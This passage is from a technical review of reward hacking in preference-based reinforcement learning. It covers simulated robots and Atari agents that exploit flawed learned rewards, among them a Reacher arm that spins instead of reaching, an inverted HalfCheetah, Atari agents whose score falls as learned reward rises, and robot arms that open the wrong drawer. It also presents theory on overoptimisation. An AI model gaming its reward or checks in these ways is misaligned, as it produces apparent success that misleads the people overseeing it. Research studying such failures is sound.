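| Itch Scratching, 52,326 | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |
| HalfCheetah, 780 | 97.1% | 1,608 / 1,101 | 1,627 / 3,447 | 40% / 86% |
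| HalfCheetah, 7,140 | 99.3% | 684 / 676 | 2,968 / 3,447 | 65% / 86% |
| HalfCheetah, 52,326 | 99.7% | 191 / 816 | 1,237 / 3,447 | 33% / 86% |

In the first four rows, the learned reward is clearly higher for the policy that does worse on the true reward. Weak training cannot explain this, because these policies did find behaviour that earns a high learned reward. In the last row, the learned reward correctly ranks the expert higher, which fits the researchers' view that reinforcement learning caused the failure there.

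The researchers think HalfCheetah results improved with more data because the task's true reward is simple. That reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives directly as an input. If they are right, success on HalfCheetah is weak evidence that a model could learn a more complicated preference, such as one for a natural gait.

Reacher shows most clearly how a small error grows. The trained arm folds up and spins instead of reaching for the target. In the training recordings, joint speed was slightly correlated with higher reward, and the model gave it a small positive weight. This had little effect on predicted rewards in the recordings, where speeds were moderate, but a spinning arm moves far faster and earns a large reward. For example, a weight of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reward at a speed of 5 and 10 at a speed of 100. The reward models for Hopper, HalfCheetah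 and the other simulated walkers also receive joint speeds as inputs, so a similar error could reward frantic leg movements.

In Feeding, the model got a relevant feature wrong. The true reward depends on the size of the spoon's distance from the mouth, whichever side the spoon is on. In most recordings, the spoon approached from the front, so its distance along one axis had the same sign in nearly all of them. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and goes behind the person's head.

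The researchers then varied the conditions one at a time. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and joint speeds, greatly improved performance in Reacher, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs left in. Removing them did not help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was the distance itself. Among the walking bodies, Ant has the most such inputs, because a rater cannot see its many contact forces in a video.

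Mistakes in the answers also made the policies much worse, even though the reward models' accuracy stayed high. The researchers simulated teachers who chose partly at random, gave less weight to earlier moments, skipped pairs of poor attempts, or answered wrongly 10% of the time. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. Teachers who chose partly at random mislabelled only about 3% of the comparisons, yet giving the model more of their answers appeared to make the policies worse.

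One possible explanation is that a reward model can fit the training clips better but be less accurate on other states. This pattern appears in two tests using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states, though the differences are modest. In Feeding, the rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the true reward on the training data than those learned from perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states reached during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130). In the other test, a larger network reduced the distance on the training data from 0.233 to 0.210 but increased it on the later states from 0.598 to 0.707.

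Hiding a relevant feature had a larger effect. When the Feeding reward model did not receive the food's position, the policy trained on it moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, succeeding in 4% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts without any information about the food, so the failure came from the information missing from the reward model.

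In Itch Scratching, the model also failed to combine its inputs to recognize a scratch, which requires contact, limited force and a change of position since the last contact. It had every measurement it needed, but performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened. A model that scores each timestep from a single observation may have similar trouble learning whether a walking robot uses both legs in turn, because that depends on several moments.

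Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to produce such mistakes, and learned the reward from comparisons of existing recordings. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Since the recordings mostly show agents that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water is a good sign of success. A reward model can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal, and a policy trained on it can then earn reward by stopping anywhere.

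One remedy is to sort the recordings into a single ranked list. The program picks the recording whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's weights, and the rater's answers determine where it belongs. If A beats B and B beats C, the program infers that A beats C without asking the rater. On a task with lava cells to avoid, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7, and the spread between runs shrank from 12.8 to 2.0. The ordinary method needed ten times as many comparisons to become as consistent.

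There is still little evidence that the remedy works. In a separate test, 2 of 25 runs failed with the new method and 6 of 25 with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also warn that the method may be sensitive to wrong answers, because the program would derive more wrong comparisons from each one. Sorting recordings more carefully also cannot reveal a movement that none of them contains.

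### A wrong assumption about how people choose

The formula for fitting the reward model assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. When the outcome of every action is certain, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

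$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest return still available from state $s$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The formula compares what was available at the start with what the clip collected plus what is still available at its end. The predicted probability of preferring the first of two clips is

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\text{regret}(\sigma^1) - \text{regret}(\sigma^2)}}.$$

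Suppose a Hopper could still collect 100 points at the start of each of two clips. In one clip it hops steadily, and in the other it lunges forward and is still falling when the clip ends.

| Clip | Available at the start | Collected in the clip | Available at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hop | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Forward throw | 100 | 14 | 20 | 66 |

A rater has a 98% probability of preferring the throw under the summed-reward formula, but almost never prefers it under the regret formula, because the throw gives up far more future reward than it gains.

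If raters judge clips by regret but the program treats their choices as based on summed rewards, the model will learn the wrong quantity. In this example the mistake is useful, because the model would give the throw a low reward and so discourage the fall. In other cases it could do harm. An overturned cheetah that rolls back onto its feet as well as it can covers no ground but has zero regret, so a rater may prefer that clip to one of a cheetah jogging lazily. The model would then give rolling over a high reward.

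*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this confusion. The optimal advantage of an action is its regret with the sign reversed, so it is zero for the best action and negative for any other. If the model learned this quantity perfectly, a policy trained on it would still behave optimally, because no behaviour could collect more than zero in total. The cheetah could not gain by falling over and getting up again, since the fall would lose more reward than the recovery earned. But if the training clips showed many recoveries and few falls, the model might learn the reward for getting up without the penalty for falling, and the cheetah could then gain reward by repeatedly falling and recovering. This is a prediction from the formulas, and the works discussed here do not report such a loop in a walking robot.

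The human evidence comes from a different kind of task, in which Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid with a destination, coins, roadblocks and sheep. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average test loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. Regret therefore fitted slightly better, typically assigning a probability of about 57% to the person's choice, compared with 54% for summed reward. Regret also led to good driving more often when the learner had between about 18 and 90 preferences. With a few hundred or more, both formulas produced near-optimal policies.

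It is uncertain how far this applies to clips of walking robots. The participants could see the whole map and had learned what each object was worth, so they could estimate what was still available. Someone watching a Hopper for a second and a half knows much less about its future. The 2017 instruction to judge only visible events also makes raters more likely to judge clips as the summed-reward formula assumes. But the instruction to prefer an upright ant leads them to take some account of the future, because an upright ant is better placed to run.

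*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers training people to answer in the way the formula assumes. It restates the evidence in favour of regret, but acknowledges that summed reward is still attractive because it makes learning simpler and much research builds on it. Estimating regret requires the best return available under the current learned reward, and that return changes every time the reward model does.

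Even if people did follow summed rewards exactly, their answers might not determine the best policy. Suppose a robot can take a safe hop worth 0 or a leap that lands half the time and otherwise ends in a fall worth −10. If a landing is worth 11, leaping gains half a point on average, and if it is worth 9, leaping loses half a point. A teacher who never makes mistakes will rank landing above the safe hop and the safe hop above falling in both cases, so the learner cannot work out whether to leap from comparisons of single jumps. Comparing clips that contain both a landing and a fall could settle this case, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a failing example for any fixed clip length. Mistakes can even help, because the learner can infer how close two clips are in value from how often people err.

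The arbitrary zero point of the learned reward causes a similar problem when episodes vary in length, because shifting it can change the best policy. If every step has a negative reward and a fall ends the episode, the best policy may be to fall as soon as possible. Knox and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why researchers often use fixed-length episodes. By contrast, they prove that with unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips, answers based on regret always identify a reward with the right optimal policies.

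### Why a small average error gives little protection

Each of these problems can leave a reward model accurate on average but badly wrong in a few places. Suppose its output is exactly right on 99.9% of the training data and too high by 10 on the remaining 0.1%. Its average error is only 0.01, but a policy that spends all its time in the faulty region receives 10 points too many at every step, or 10,000 over a 1,000-step episode.

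A held-out test could easily miss such a region. Holding back 37% of 700 two-clip comparisons leaves about 518 clips for testing. If one clip in a thousand shows the faulty movement, there is a 60% chance that no test clip shows it, and about a 25% chance that none of the full 1,400 clips does.

The general relation takes only a few lines to derive, assuming finitely many states and actions and two rewards on the same scale. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the training data with state $s$ and action $a$, and let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends there. Write $\varepsilon$ for the average error on the data, and $J(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ for the policy's average true and learned reward per step. Then

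$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\le\; \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)| \;\le\; C_\pi\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{D(s,a)}.$$

The number $C_\pi$ measures how heavily the policy concentrates on behaviour that is rare in the data. In the example it is $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$, and $1{,}000 \times 0.01$ gives exactly the error of 10.

The same bound limits how much true reward training can lose. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the learned one. The learned reward may undervalue $\pi^*$ by at most $C_{\pi^*}\varepsilon$ and overvalue $\hat\pi$ by at most $C_{\hat\pi}\varepsilon$. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as high as $\pi^*$ on the learned reward,

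$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; (C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,\varepsilon.$$

This shortfall is also called regret, here defined for a whole policy rather than a clip. If both values of $C$ are at most 1,000 and the average error is 0.0005, the shortfall is at most 1 point per step. A sufficiently accurate model is therefore safe to optimise if the data cover everything a policy might do.

Without that condition, a model with a low average error $\varepsilon$ can still be wrong by any amount $M$ on some movement, as long as that movement makes up no more than $\varepsilon/M$ of the data. If the movement is missing from the data, as with the upside-down cheetah, $C_{\hat\pi}$ is infinite and the bound sets no limit on the error. A few hundred clips leave out most combinations of positions and torques, so the network has to generalise from similar movements, and the bound doesn't guarantee that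 it will do so correctly.

### When do two rewards leave no room for hacking?

Skalse and colleagues (2022) required more than a small loss of true reward. They called a learned reward unhackable only if a policy change that raises it never lowers the true reward. Their theorem shows that no useful learned reward meets this standard if it ranks policies differently from the true reward, because a policy can mix behaviours, such as three different gaits.

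| Behaviour | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Walk | 2 | 5 |
| Run | 10 | 10 |
| Run in 35% of episodes, stand still in the rest | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Both rewards rank running above walking and walking above standing, but only the true reward ranks the mixture above walking. So a change from the mixture to walking raises the learned reward and lowers the true one.

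The proof generalises this example. When two rewards share the same best and worst policies, any other policy is worth as much as some mixture of those two policies. For walking, the best policy's share of that mixture is 20% under the true reward and 50% under the learned one. If the shares differ, the rewards disagree about whether the policy is better than a mixture with a share in between, such as the 35% above. They avoid such disagreements only if the shares match for every policy, in which case they rank all policies identically.

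This version of the argument requires a policy that makes a decision at the start of an episode and sticks to it. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose each action from the current state alone. The result also holds when only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic policies are considered.

A hackable pair may also do no harm, as with the body with three gaits. If training finds the best policy under the learned reward, the body will run, which is also best under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues consider behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward much less worrying than the reverse, because training on the proxy is unlikely to discover it. They still describe learned rewards as "almost certainly hackable" and recommend using them only to train policies in a safe, controlled setting, with separate checks before deployment.

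*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition for an unhackable proxy too restrictive. It also objects to counting every case in which optimising one reward lowers another as reward hacking. Training a robot on the negated true reward would lower the true reward, but the negated reward was never a reasonable proxy. The paper argues that a definition of reward hacking should require a reasonable proxy and set a threshold below which the outcome counts as hacking.

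Under the resulting definition, as stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), hacking is possible if the proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, a trusted starting point, but the best policy under the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Only one of the two constructed examples meets this definition. Suppose the reference policy for the cheetah runs upright at speeds between 3 and 5, averaging 4. The learned reward correlates perfectly with the true reward on this behaviour, but the inverted gait earns only 1 point of true reward per step, so this counts as reward hacking. In the example with three gaits, the best policy under the learned reward is running, which no reference policy can beat, so this does not count.

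Experiments have found different relationships between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models for HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2D on 5,000 comparisons by a scripted teacher, adding information about the strength of each preference. Accuracy generally rose, and the policies also improved. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), however, some reward models predicted preferences markedly better than others, yet the resulting policies were of similar quality across 12 D4RL tasks. These policies were trained on fixed recordings, and algorithms for such training usually keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. That may have hidden differences between the reward models that would have mattered if the policies could have tried new movements.

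## What happens when the learned reward is frozen and optimised?

Once people stop comparing clips, nothing corrects the reward model, but a policy can keep training on it for millions of steps. Some researchers have collected all the comparisons at the start of training and let the policy continue on the resulting reward. Others have waited until a policy had learned the task, frozen the reward model that trained alongside it, and used it to train a new policy from scratch. Both approaches have often led to lower true reward, though the reason is harder to tell for walking robots.

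### Comparisons collected only at the start

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports experiments that removed parts of the method one at a time. One variant gathered all its comparisons at the start of training. On the MuJoCo tasks, a scripted teacher answered 700 comparisons per run, and each learning curve averages five runs. The researchers call this variant's performance poor. The curves show only the true reward, and the discussion doesn't single out any robot task, so it is unclear whether Hopper or HalfCheetah moved strangely or just learned little.

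"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" attributes the low scores from the frozen reward model to changes in the policy's behaviour during training. A reward model fitted only to a twitching cheetah has to extrapolate to score a later gallop, and maximising its incomplete reward can produce what the paper calls "bizarre behavior".

Their example comes from the Atari game Pong, where the reward was also learned from a scripted teacher's comparisons. When all the comparisons were collected early, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same sequence of shots in an endless volley. The early clips probably showed many lost points and very few winning shots, because an untrained player loses most points.

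The paper's introduction claims that collecting feedback throughout training prevents the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. For the robots, this experiment supports only the weaker claim that later feedback raises the true reward.

### Frozen rewards in Atari

A reward model from the end of a successful run should be much better than one fitted to early clips. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested whether such a model is good enough to train a new agent. They learned rewards for nine Atari games from comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. Some experiments added comparisons that ranked an expert's play above the agent's. A scripted teacher gave most of the answers, up to 6,800 per run. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent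 on it from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside the reward model, although it had a finished reward model from the start of training. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The researchers plotted one run of each of these three games, and the learned reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

The rising learned reward shows that the agents had found behaviour the reward model overrated. Poor exploration alone could explain a low score, since all three games are hard to explore and agents without demonstrations made no progress in two of them, but it would not make the learned reward rise.

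Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen rewards. During ordinary training, the game score also dropped temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially when the teacher's answers contained mistakes. They argue that these drops were temporary because an exploit soon fills the agent's clips, where the teacher can mark it down. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports a similar benefit in language models, using simulations with a known true reward. Overoptimisation, in which the true reward falls as the learned reward keeps rising, diminished over several rounds of refitting the reward model.

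### Retraining HalfCheetah from scratch

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) applies the same test to a simulated running body. The researchers trained a policy, the sampler, alongside a reward model. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy, the relearner, from random weights. Both policies learned by soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses stored experience and encourages some randomness in the actions.

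The researchers learned a reward for HalfCheetah from comparisons made by a scripted teacher. The teacher chose between clips at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it sometimes preferred the worse clip. Each run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, 40 in each of 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, from 20,000 steps per round (1 million in total) to 160,000 (8 million in total).

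The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times at each budget and trained five relearners on each learned reward, for 50 relearners per budget. They scored samplers and relearners on the true reward. Larger budgets gave better samplers but worse relearners, so a researcher who looked only at the samplers would have ranked the learned rewards in the wrong order.

The proposed explanation is that a larger budget produces fewer clips of early learning. Suppose, for illustration, that a sampler needs 480,000 steps to learn to run. At the smallest budget this takes 24 rounds, so 960 of the 2,000 comparisons show a cheetah that is still learning. At the largest budget it takes 3 rounds, so only 120 comparisons do, and the other 1,880 show a cheetah that already runs well. A reward model trained on the second set has many examples comparing a fast run with a slightly faster one, but few comparing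 a stumble with a first useful step. The relearner starts out stumbling, so it depends on the comparisons that this set mostly lacks.

As evidence, the researchers plotted the true rewards of the clips from one example run at each budget. With 8 million steps the clips cluster at high reward, and with 1 million they cover the range more evenly. This pattern fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it. A direct test would add clips of clumsy cheetahs to the 8-million-step set and train new relearners on the expanded set.

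Another possibility, which the study does not examine, is that the reward model came to depend on position along the track. The observations in this version of HalfCheetah include position, which the standard version hides, so that they contain everything needed to compute the true reward. Good policies get further along the track, so a reward model trained mostly on their runs could give misleading rewards to a policy early in training that is still near the starting point.

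### The gridworld and its ensembles

The same paper has a simpler experiment in which the cause is visible. An agent moves around a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and the true reward favours staying in the "inside" half. The learned reward again came from a scripted teacher's comparisons. Because the grid is small, the researchers could compute the relearner's policy directly instead of training it by trial and error. This policy maximises the frozen reward plus a small bonus for randomness.

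With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned a true return near zero. The samplers had spent most of their time inside, so few clips showed the outside half, and the networks gave some cells there high rewards for no reason. The researchers call these errors "reward delusions". A relearner that maximises the reward goes to the largest delusion if it exceeds the reward available inside.

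The researchers then averaged five reward models. Over 20 repetitions, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers' own performance barely changed. If the five models made independent errors of equal size outside their training data, averaging would shrink the spread of their errors to $1/\sqrt5$ (about 45%) of a single model's and make extreme errors much less likely. Models trained on overlapping comparisons share some of their errors, so the real reduction should be smaller, and any error common to all five would remain.

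It is not known whether this would help in HalfCheetah, because those experiments used a single reward model. Longer sampler training, which did harm elsewhere, did not significantly hurt the relearners in a second gridworld, a 10 by 10 room with a reward in one corner. This was true even though the learned reward drifted away from the true one after 400,000 steps. The researchers suggest that a sampler in such a small world either finds the best policy or fails to explore at all, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

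They note that HalfCheetah's true reward is easy to learn because it is a nearly linear function of the model's inputs, and that rewards for more complex behaviour might fail differently. They add that their failures may not have the same cause as those in Atari, and that the two changes that helped, averaging and shorter sampler training, may not help at a larger scale.

Later robotics papers have discussed this concern without settling it. *FLoRA* (2025), which adapts an existing reward model to new preferences about style, warns, citing earlier work, that learned rewards can fail to train new agents from scratch. It adds that overfitting a reward to part of the state space can make the policy worse and erase what the model had learned elsewhere.

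*MAPL* (2026) may be a counterexample. Its reward models for robot locomotion were trained on 500 pairs of recordings, which GPT-5-mini, a language model, compared in place of people. The researchers trained five policies with each method, from different random starting weights. By the end of training, policies using *MAPL*'s rewards followed the commanded speed about as well as policies using a carefully tuned hand-written reward, and better on some terrains. This counts as successful retraining only if the reward models stayed fixed while the policies trained. The score measures only how closely the robot follows the commanded speed, so a robot with an ugly gait could still score well.

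### Reward hacking or poor guidance?

A relearner can earn a low true return without exploiting the reward model. Suppose the true reward is the cheetah's speed, and a sampler runs at speed 8. The frozen reward is accurate above speed 5 but zero below it, because few clips showed slower movement. A relearner that speeds up from 0 to 2 gets no reward for the improvement and may never reach 5. Over a 1,000-step episode, its learned return is zero and the sampler's is 8,000, so the reward model still ranks the two policies correctly.

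Suppose instead that the model gives 10 points per step to a cheetah shaking on the spot, a movement missing from its training clips. The relearner hacks this reward by learning to shake, and collects 10,000 points, more than the sampler, while covering no ground. The true return is about zero in both cases, so only the learned return distinguishes them.

This test is useful for the experiments that trained new policies on frozen learned rewards, including the HalfCheetah experiments in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

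| Experiment | Learned return of the new policy | True return | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Atari games (Ibarz and colleagues) | rises during training | falls during training | reward hacking |
| Grid with two rooms, single reward model (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*) | close to the highest possible | near zero in many runs | reward hacking |
| HalfCheetah, 780 comparisons (*Causal Confusion*) | above the expert's | under half the expert's | reward hacking |
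| HalfCheetah, 52,326 comparisons (*Causal Confusion*) | below the expert's | about a third of the expert's | weak training |
| HalfCheetah, sampler and relearner (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*) | not reported | falls as the sampler's budget grows | open |

The best-known retraining failure in simulated locomotion is therefore the one with the least certain cause. The researchers hypothesise that the learned reward gives poor supervision to policies early in training, which is closer to the flat-reward case than to the shaking cheetah. Running the sampler and the retrained policies under the same frozen reward and comparing their total rewards would be enough to settle the question.

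The distinction matters less for someone who wants to reuse the reward to train a larger network or try a better algorithm, since the reward has failed at that in either case. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* argues that a method whose rewards cannot train a new policy has at most learned a policy, using the reward as a training aid. Someone who only needs one working cheetah can keep the sampler and discard the reward.

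### More optimisation of hand-written proxies

A flawed reward might do little harm under weak optimisation and a lot under strong optimisation. The sampler-relearner study can't show whether this happens, because a larger sampler budget also changed the reward. To isolate the effect of optimisation strength, researchers have to keep the reward fixed and vary how hard they optimise it.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, systematically studied how agents optimise nine deliberately flawed, hand-written proxy rewards. Their tasks were traffic control, COVID response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid, so none involved locomotion. The researchers varied the size of the policy network by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the task, and in some tasks also varied the training time, the precision of the actions or the quality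 of the observations.

Pan and colleagues found that stronger agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In one traffic task, the policy controls cars that merge onto a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge in a way that slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks stopped their own cars on the ramp, which kept the many highway cars moving fast but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size, and four of the nine proxies showed a jump of this kind.

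However, they found no misalignment with four of the nine proxies. One of these, in Riverraid, rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the game score rose too. Extra optimisation hurts when the agent can reach a behaviour that scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, and stronger agents can reach more behaviours.

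### Searching harder against a learned reward

The most direct evidence for MuJoCo bodies comes from *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026). Bakshi and Bose trained reward models for HalfCheetah and Hopper on crowd-sourced human comparisons of 200-step clips, with 2,000 comparisons for each body. People agreed with the true reward's ranking on 73% of the HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of the Hopper pairs.

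A planner, rather than a newly trained policy, optimised these frozen rewards. At every step, it took the torques that a policy trained to imitate the recorded behaviour intended for the next 20 steps, made 256 noisy variations of them, and simulated each one. It scored these plans with the learned reward, averaged them with more weight on the high scorers, and carried out the first action of the average. A temperature setting controls the weights. All plans count about equally when the temperature is high, and lowering it shifts weight towards the best plans until the top scorer gets almost all of it, which amounts to optimising the learned reward more strongly.

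The researchers repeated the search with the true reward in place of the learned one, to separate the reward model's faults from the planner's. The table gives average true returns over 200-step episodes.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating policy, no planner | 412 | 502 |
| Planner with equal weights (no search) | 233 | 418 |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 |
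| True reward, gentle search | 884 | 575 |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 |

HalfCheetah shows the pattern expected from overoptimisation. Gentle search on the learned reward roughly doubled the return compared with no search, but hard search lost almost all of that gain. The same hard search on the true reward gave the best result in the table. The gap between gentle and hard search on the learned reward was 218 points, nearly five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The return also fell under hard search, from 377 to 255, when the planner simulated its plans with a learned physics model.

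Hopper provides weaker evidence of reward hacking. Hard search lowered its return by 112 points under the learned reward, but by 179 under the true reward. Most of these Hoppers fell before the episode ended, and a plan that covers only 20 steps can score very well just before a fall. The planner's short horizon can therefore explain the drop without any flaw in the reward model. Returns were still lower with the learned reward than with the true one at both search settings.

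Bakshi and Bose derive why a learned reward can help a gentle search and ruin a hard one. Suppose the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best $k$ of $N$ plans, and let $\sigma$ be the spread (standard deviation) of the reward model's error across all $N$. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{learned gain} - \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{k}-1}.$$

Both gains are relative to the average plan, and both rewards are on the same scale. The square root measures how far the planner has moved from treating all plans equally.

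For example, suppose the learned scores of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The 64 highest-scoring plans have a mean score about 1.27 above average. The possible loss is $0.5 \times \sqrt3 \approx 0.87$, so their mean true return must be at least 0.4 above average. The single highest-scoring plan scores about 2.8 above average, but its possible loss is $0.5 \times \sqrt{255} \approx 8$, so its true return could be 5.2 below average. This happens if the reward model is right about the other 255 plans and overrates this one by 8, which gives the errors a standard deviation of only 0.5. Drawing more plans makes the worst case for the top plan worse, because the possible loss grows much faster than the best score.

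That is the worst case, and real errors are seldom so concentrated. A second result describes what happens along the way. Let $\eta$ be the strength of the search, the inverse of the temperature, and let $m(\eta)$ be the average true return of the plans under the resulting weights. As the search gets harder, this average changes at the rate

$$m'(\eta) = \text{covariance of true and learned return},$$

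with the covariance taken over the plans under the same weights. The average true return rises as long as the two returns are positively correlated among the plans the planner currently favours. A reward model may separate falling from running quite well, which is enough for a gentle search. Once only fast runs remain, it has to rank those correctly too, and if it ranks them backwards, further search lowers the true return.

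This turning point came early in the experiments. For HalfCheetah, the fitted curve peaks when the search is about as selective as one that spreads the weight evenly over the best 61 of 256 plans. For Hopper, the equivalent number is 94.

A stronger optimiser did not always do worse. The researchers also tried the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples plans around the best ones so far. With the true reward, it was the strongest optimiser they tested. With the learned rewards, it scored 423 on HalfCheetah, well above the 262 from hard search, but only 195 on Hopper. These numbers do not isolate the strength of the optimiser, because the cross-entropy method used the average of five reward models plus a bonus for disagreement among them, while the ordinary search used one model at a time. Harder search also helped throughout in a task where a robot arm opens a window, with a reward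 learned from scripted comparisons.

The planner looks only 20 steps ahead and stays near the imitating policy's actions at every step. A policy trained for millions of steps can drift much further from the recorded behaviour, so it might find larger errors in the reward or settle into a strange but stable gait. The HalfCheetah result shows that intensive search can exploit a reward learned from people's comparisons. No one has tested how far performance would fall if a policy were trained on the same reward.

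### Failures that grow together with success

*CriticHack* trains policies on frozen learned rewards, but not for locomotion. Luo, Xu and colleagues studied the drawer-opening arm described earlier and an arm that stacks cubes. Each training run adjusted a policy network of about 250 million weights over 5,040 attempts. The simulator recorded which object the arm had moved, independently of the reward model.

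The drawer failure also occurred with another frozen visual reward model. When the researchers replaced Robometer with RoboReward-8B, the success rate rose by 5.9 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. In the stacking task, the arm had to put a red cube on a wooden block while a cube of nearly the same colour lay beside it. Training on Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in one arrangement and eliminated this mistake in two others. The researchers had predicted all three outcomes before training.

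Their predictions rest on a formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty for leaving the initial policy:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the initial probability of an attempt $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ is its learned reward, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it competes with, which in the drawer task are all the other attempts.

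Before training, Robometer scored successes 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. Given the shares in the first row of the table below, the other failures averaged about 0.18. A rough calculation that assigns every attempt the average score for its type gives the following shares.

| | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
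| $\beta = 0.5$ | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Wrong-drawer failures more than double even though the reward model ranks successes highest throughout. They replace attempts that score even lower. In the actual experiments, these failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so gentler optimisation only slowed the increase.

The outcome of very strong optimisation depends on the highest individual scores rather than the averages. In a simplified version of the drawer task, the policy chose among only 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that shape the arm's movement. One of the training algorithms concentrated on the sequences with the highest Robometer scores, which mostly opened the wrong drawer. Wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and the success rate fell in both runs.

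The formula does not depend on the kind of robot, so it should also apply to a Hopper whose early attempts mostly end in falls. Clumsy lunges that score well above falls would become more common at first, even if the reward model scored steady hops higher still. With stronger optimisation, lunges would disappear if the highest-scoring attempts were hops, and take over if they were lunges.

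## Do more or better-chosen comparisons prevent exploitation?

People can reject a new exploit only while they are still comparing clips, before the reward is frozen. Even then, more comparisons don't guarantee a correction, because the exploit has to appear in a clip paired with better behaviour, and the rater has to recognise it. Later methods have tried to make this more likely by changing which movements people see and what they are asked. Most tests of these methods report only true return or task success, which measure whether a policy learned its task but give little evidence of whether it exploited the reward during training.

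### How a comparison corrects an exploit

The cheetah whose reward depends only on speed gets more reward for running on its back than for running upright, so training makes the inverted gait more common. The program cuts new clips from this behaviour, and a rater who wants an upright run rejects the inverted one. To fit that answer, the reward model has to lower its reward for the inverted gait or raise it for the upright one. Once the upright gait gets more reward, further training turns the cheetah back onto its feet. Nobody had to foresee the exploit, because it appeared in the clips the rater compared.

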